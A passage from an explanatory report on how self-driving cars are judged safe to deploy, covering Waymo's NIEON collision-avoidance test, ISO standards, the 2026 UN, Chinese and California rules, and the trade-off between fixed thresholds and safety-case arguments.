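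Waymo's review covers far more than any benchmark does, but outsiders can't repeat the deployment decision because the paper leaves out the targets and two boards could weigh the same twelve reports differently. To reduce confirmation bias, a team separate from the testers writes the safety case, though the review is still internal.

According to Favarò and colleagues, Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has committed to having its safety decision validated. In their view, neither developer specifies how to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) also reports that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness.

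The criteria don't depend on a particular software design, so a developer could apply them to an end-to-end policy. The system safety analysis would probably be harder because it involves tracing hazards to individual components, and a single network has few separate components to examine.

### Waymo's attentive-driver test

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) details the collision avoidance test, which covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. The benchmark is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. All real drivers sometimes look away, so NIEON is a stricter standard than an average driver. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

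NIEON's response time comes from a straight line fitted to human data:

response time = a + b × (time the surprising event takes to develop)

A lower value of *a* makes the model respond sooner, and Waymo uses a lower one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers then try braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and count whichever turns out best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the result.

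The test works like this:

1. Engineers list possible conflicts from the planned operational design domain, crash records and Waymo's own driving data.
2. They stage many of these on a test track and record what the sensors pick up. In simulation, they can then change other road users' speeds or positions to make a collision more likely. If a conflict is too dangerous to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well.
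3. The new release and NIEON each drive through every scenario.
4. Software counts collisions and serious injury events. An impact counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
5. To pass, the release must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group of similar scenarios, and also across all vehicle conflicts and all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

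Before its driverless launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. The release passed, but the paper doesn't give the collision counts.

A car can pass even if it has collisions that an attentive driver would avoid. The groups contain about 370 scenarios on average. Suppose NIEON collides in 60 of the scenarios in one group. If the car avoids 40 of those collisions but has 38 that NIEON would have avoided, its total is 58 and it passes. Kusano and colleagues accept some collisions that NIEON would have avoided because its free choice of manoeuvre makes it impractical to beat in every scenario.

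The scenarios also concentrate on conflicts of medium difficulty, because these best separate good responses from bad ones. A car that fails to see a white trailer in plain view might therefore do well on them, and Waymo relies on other methods to catch such failures. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result can't be converted into a crash rate.

Waymo also checked the list against its supervised test drives. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions that might have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over, all in conflicts started by another road user. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. Nearly half of the missing ones involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added scenarios for these events, but a gap of that size suggests others remained.

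Waymo also checks the simulator separately. For each driverless launch, it repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it has slowed no more. These checks are sensible for a simulator that should err on the side of caution, but it could still pass if it missed a real collision in one scenario and produced a false one in another. The mannequins also stand in for pedestrians and cyclists, while 52% of the San Francisco and Phoenix scenarios involve conflicts with vehicles.

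### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as a network failing to recognise a pedestrian. *Risk Management Core* (2023) concludes from this standard and an older one that developers must define how much risk is acceptable. Favarò and colleagues note that ISO 21448 allows the criteria for acceptable risk to be numerical or qualitative. Under the standard, developers should also cover as many known hazardous scenarios as possible.

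ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing, offers two kinds of objective, according to Kusano and colleagues. A developer can set an upper limit on a rate, such as less than one hazardous action in x hours, or require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful driver could prevent. Waymo combines the two by comparing the car with NIEON and setting targets for whole groups of scenarios.

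### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The first of two sets, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will apply in every country that has signed the underlying agreement, unless that country objects or opts out. The second set is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can use as a basis for their own rules. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together.

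The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that neither prescribes fixed test procedures. The manufacturer instead needs a safety management system and a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft GTR has no single pass mark for performance.

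A low imitation error wouldn't by itself meet the standard of being as safe as a careful driver, because it measures how closely a policy's path matches a human driver's. A manufacturer could still include it in a safety case, but would need to argue that it predicts collisions. That would be difficult because offline error correlates only weakly with closed-loop driving performance.

How strict the rules are will depend on who reviews the safety cases. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in spring 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit its reference document in June 2027, several months after the rules take effect. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems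 Adopted*, 2026).

### EU, Chinese and American rules

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the EU's regulation for automated vehicles, 2022/1426, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and uses human driving as the baseline. The baseline has to suit the system's operational design domain, so a developer can't compare a car that drives only on quiet roads with people who drive everywhere. The review warns that it is unclear how to deal with concerns that don't show up in accident statistics.

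China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. The standard covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one. Some of its requirements describe specific behaviour; for example, if the person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must bring itself to a safer state and be able to change lanes to do so. In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry describes its national standards as more detailed than the UN's.

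In the United States, the federal regulator NHTSA invites developers to publish safety self-assessments. These are voluntary, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must still meet the ordinary vehicle safety standards and report crashes and defects. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA also asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation, partly to help it decide on future domestic rules.

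California requires much more evidence. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

This numerical threshold is very weak. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash would only rule out crash rates above 30 per million miles, about 16 times the American rate for reported crashes. The rules don't require a crash-free record either. Applicants submit data on mileage, collisions, hard braking and any occasions when a driverless car got stuck, and the DMV judges the results.

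The company also has to describe its safety case, which must address risks specific to machine learning. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it didn't prescribe a standard because no single one covers automated driving. It asks companies to explain how their evidence supports the case rather than submit all of it, but it can request more and consult outside experts. Some companies objected that this goes beyond the definition of a safety case in industry standards such as UL 4600. The DMV rejected that objection but agreed to drop disengagement reports, which it found gave little insight into safety.

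The DMV has to be satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington's lawyers point out that the rules don't define this term.

### Retrained policies

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed
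- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

A company can retrain its driving policy, or even replace the entire neural network, without an amended permit if the cars, streets and hours stay the same. To run its cars an hour later at night, however, it has to update its safety case, drive another 25,000 test miles and wait for approval.

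Driving 25,000 test miles with every new version would reveal little about its safety. A version with ten times the human rate of reported crashes would still have about a 62% chance of covering that distance without one. The testing would also delay safety fixes, and the same rules require companies to provide updates at least once a year or as needed for safety.

So the main check on a retrained policy before release is the company's own. Waymo's method is to evaluate each release candidate, compare its predicted collisions with those of earlier releases and monitor the release closely as it spreads through the fleet. But a Waymo release in August 2025 still introduced the school bus fault, so this kind of review can miss a serious change in behaviour. After release, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area or hours, or suspend cars under an open recall.

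### Thresholds or arguments?

A fixed threshold holds every company to the same test, lets outsiders check the result, and prevents anyone from relaxing the requirement after seeing the score. With an undefined standard like "unreasonable risk", a company can't know in advance what will satisfy the regulator, and the public can't easily tell whether an approval was justified.

The most important outcomes, such as deaths, are too rare for their rates to be measured before deployment. A regulator could set a threshold for something easier to measure, but developers could then train on that measure, as they already do with NAVSIM's scores.

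The results of even a good test can need interpretation. In one Waymo release, the number of simulated collisions rose in a group of pedestrian scenarios. Kusano and colleagues found that the car had begun to brake early and hard where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, and the release still met the NIEON standard. A rule against any increase in simulated collisions would have blocked the release. But a company can always find a reason to dismiss a worse number, so it helps that Waymo had chosen the NIEON comparison beforehand.

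Comparing an automated car with a careful driver also requires numbers, such as the driver's response time. If the regulator doesn't choose the response time, the developer will. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the reference driver brakes at 7 m/s². The driver stops just short of the pedestrian with a response time of 0.75 s, but hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s with a response time of 1 s. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s would therefore fail the comparison if the response time were set at 0.75 s and pass if it were set at 1 s.

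*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes using both approaches in sequence. A system first takes prescriptive tests, and failing one ends the evaluation. If it passes, assessors consider how likely and severe its remaining failures are, and whether that risk is tolerable. This seems better than either approach alone. Assessors don't need a long argument to establish whether a car waits for a stopped school bus, and a regulator could require every retrained policy to pass such a test before release. Assessors would still have to judge how well the tests cover the roads where the car will drive.
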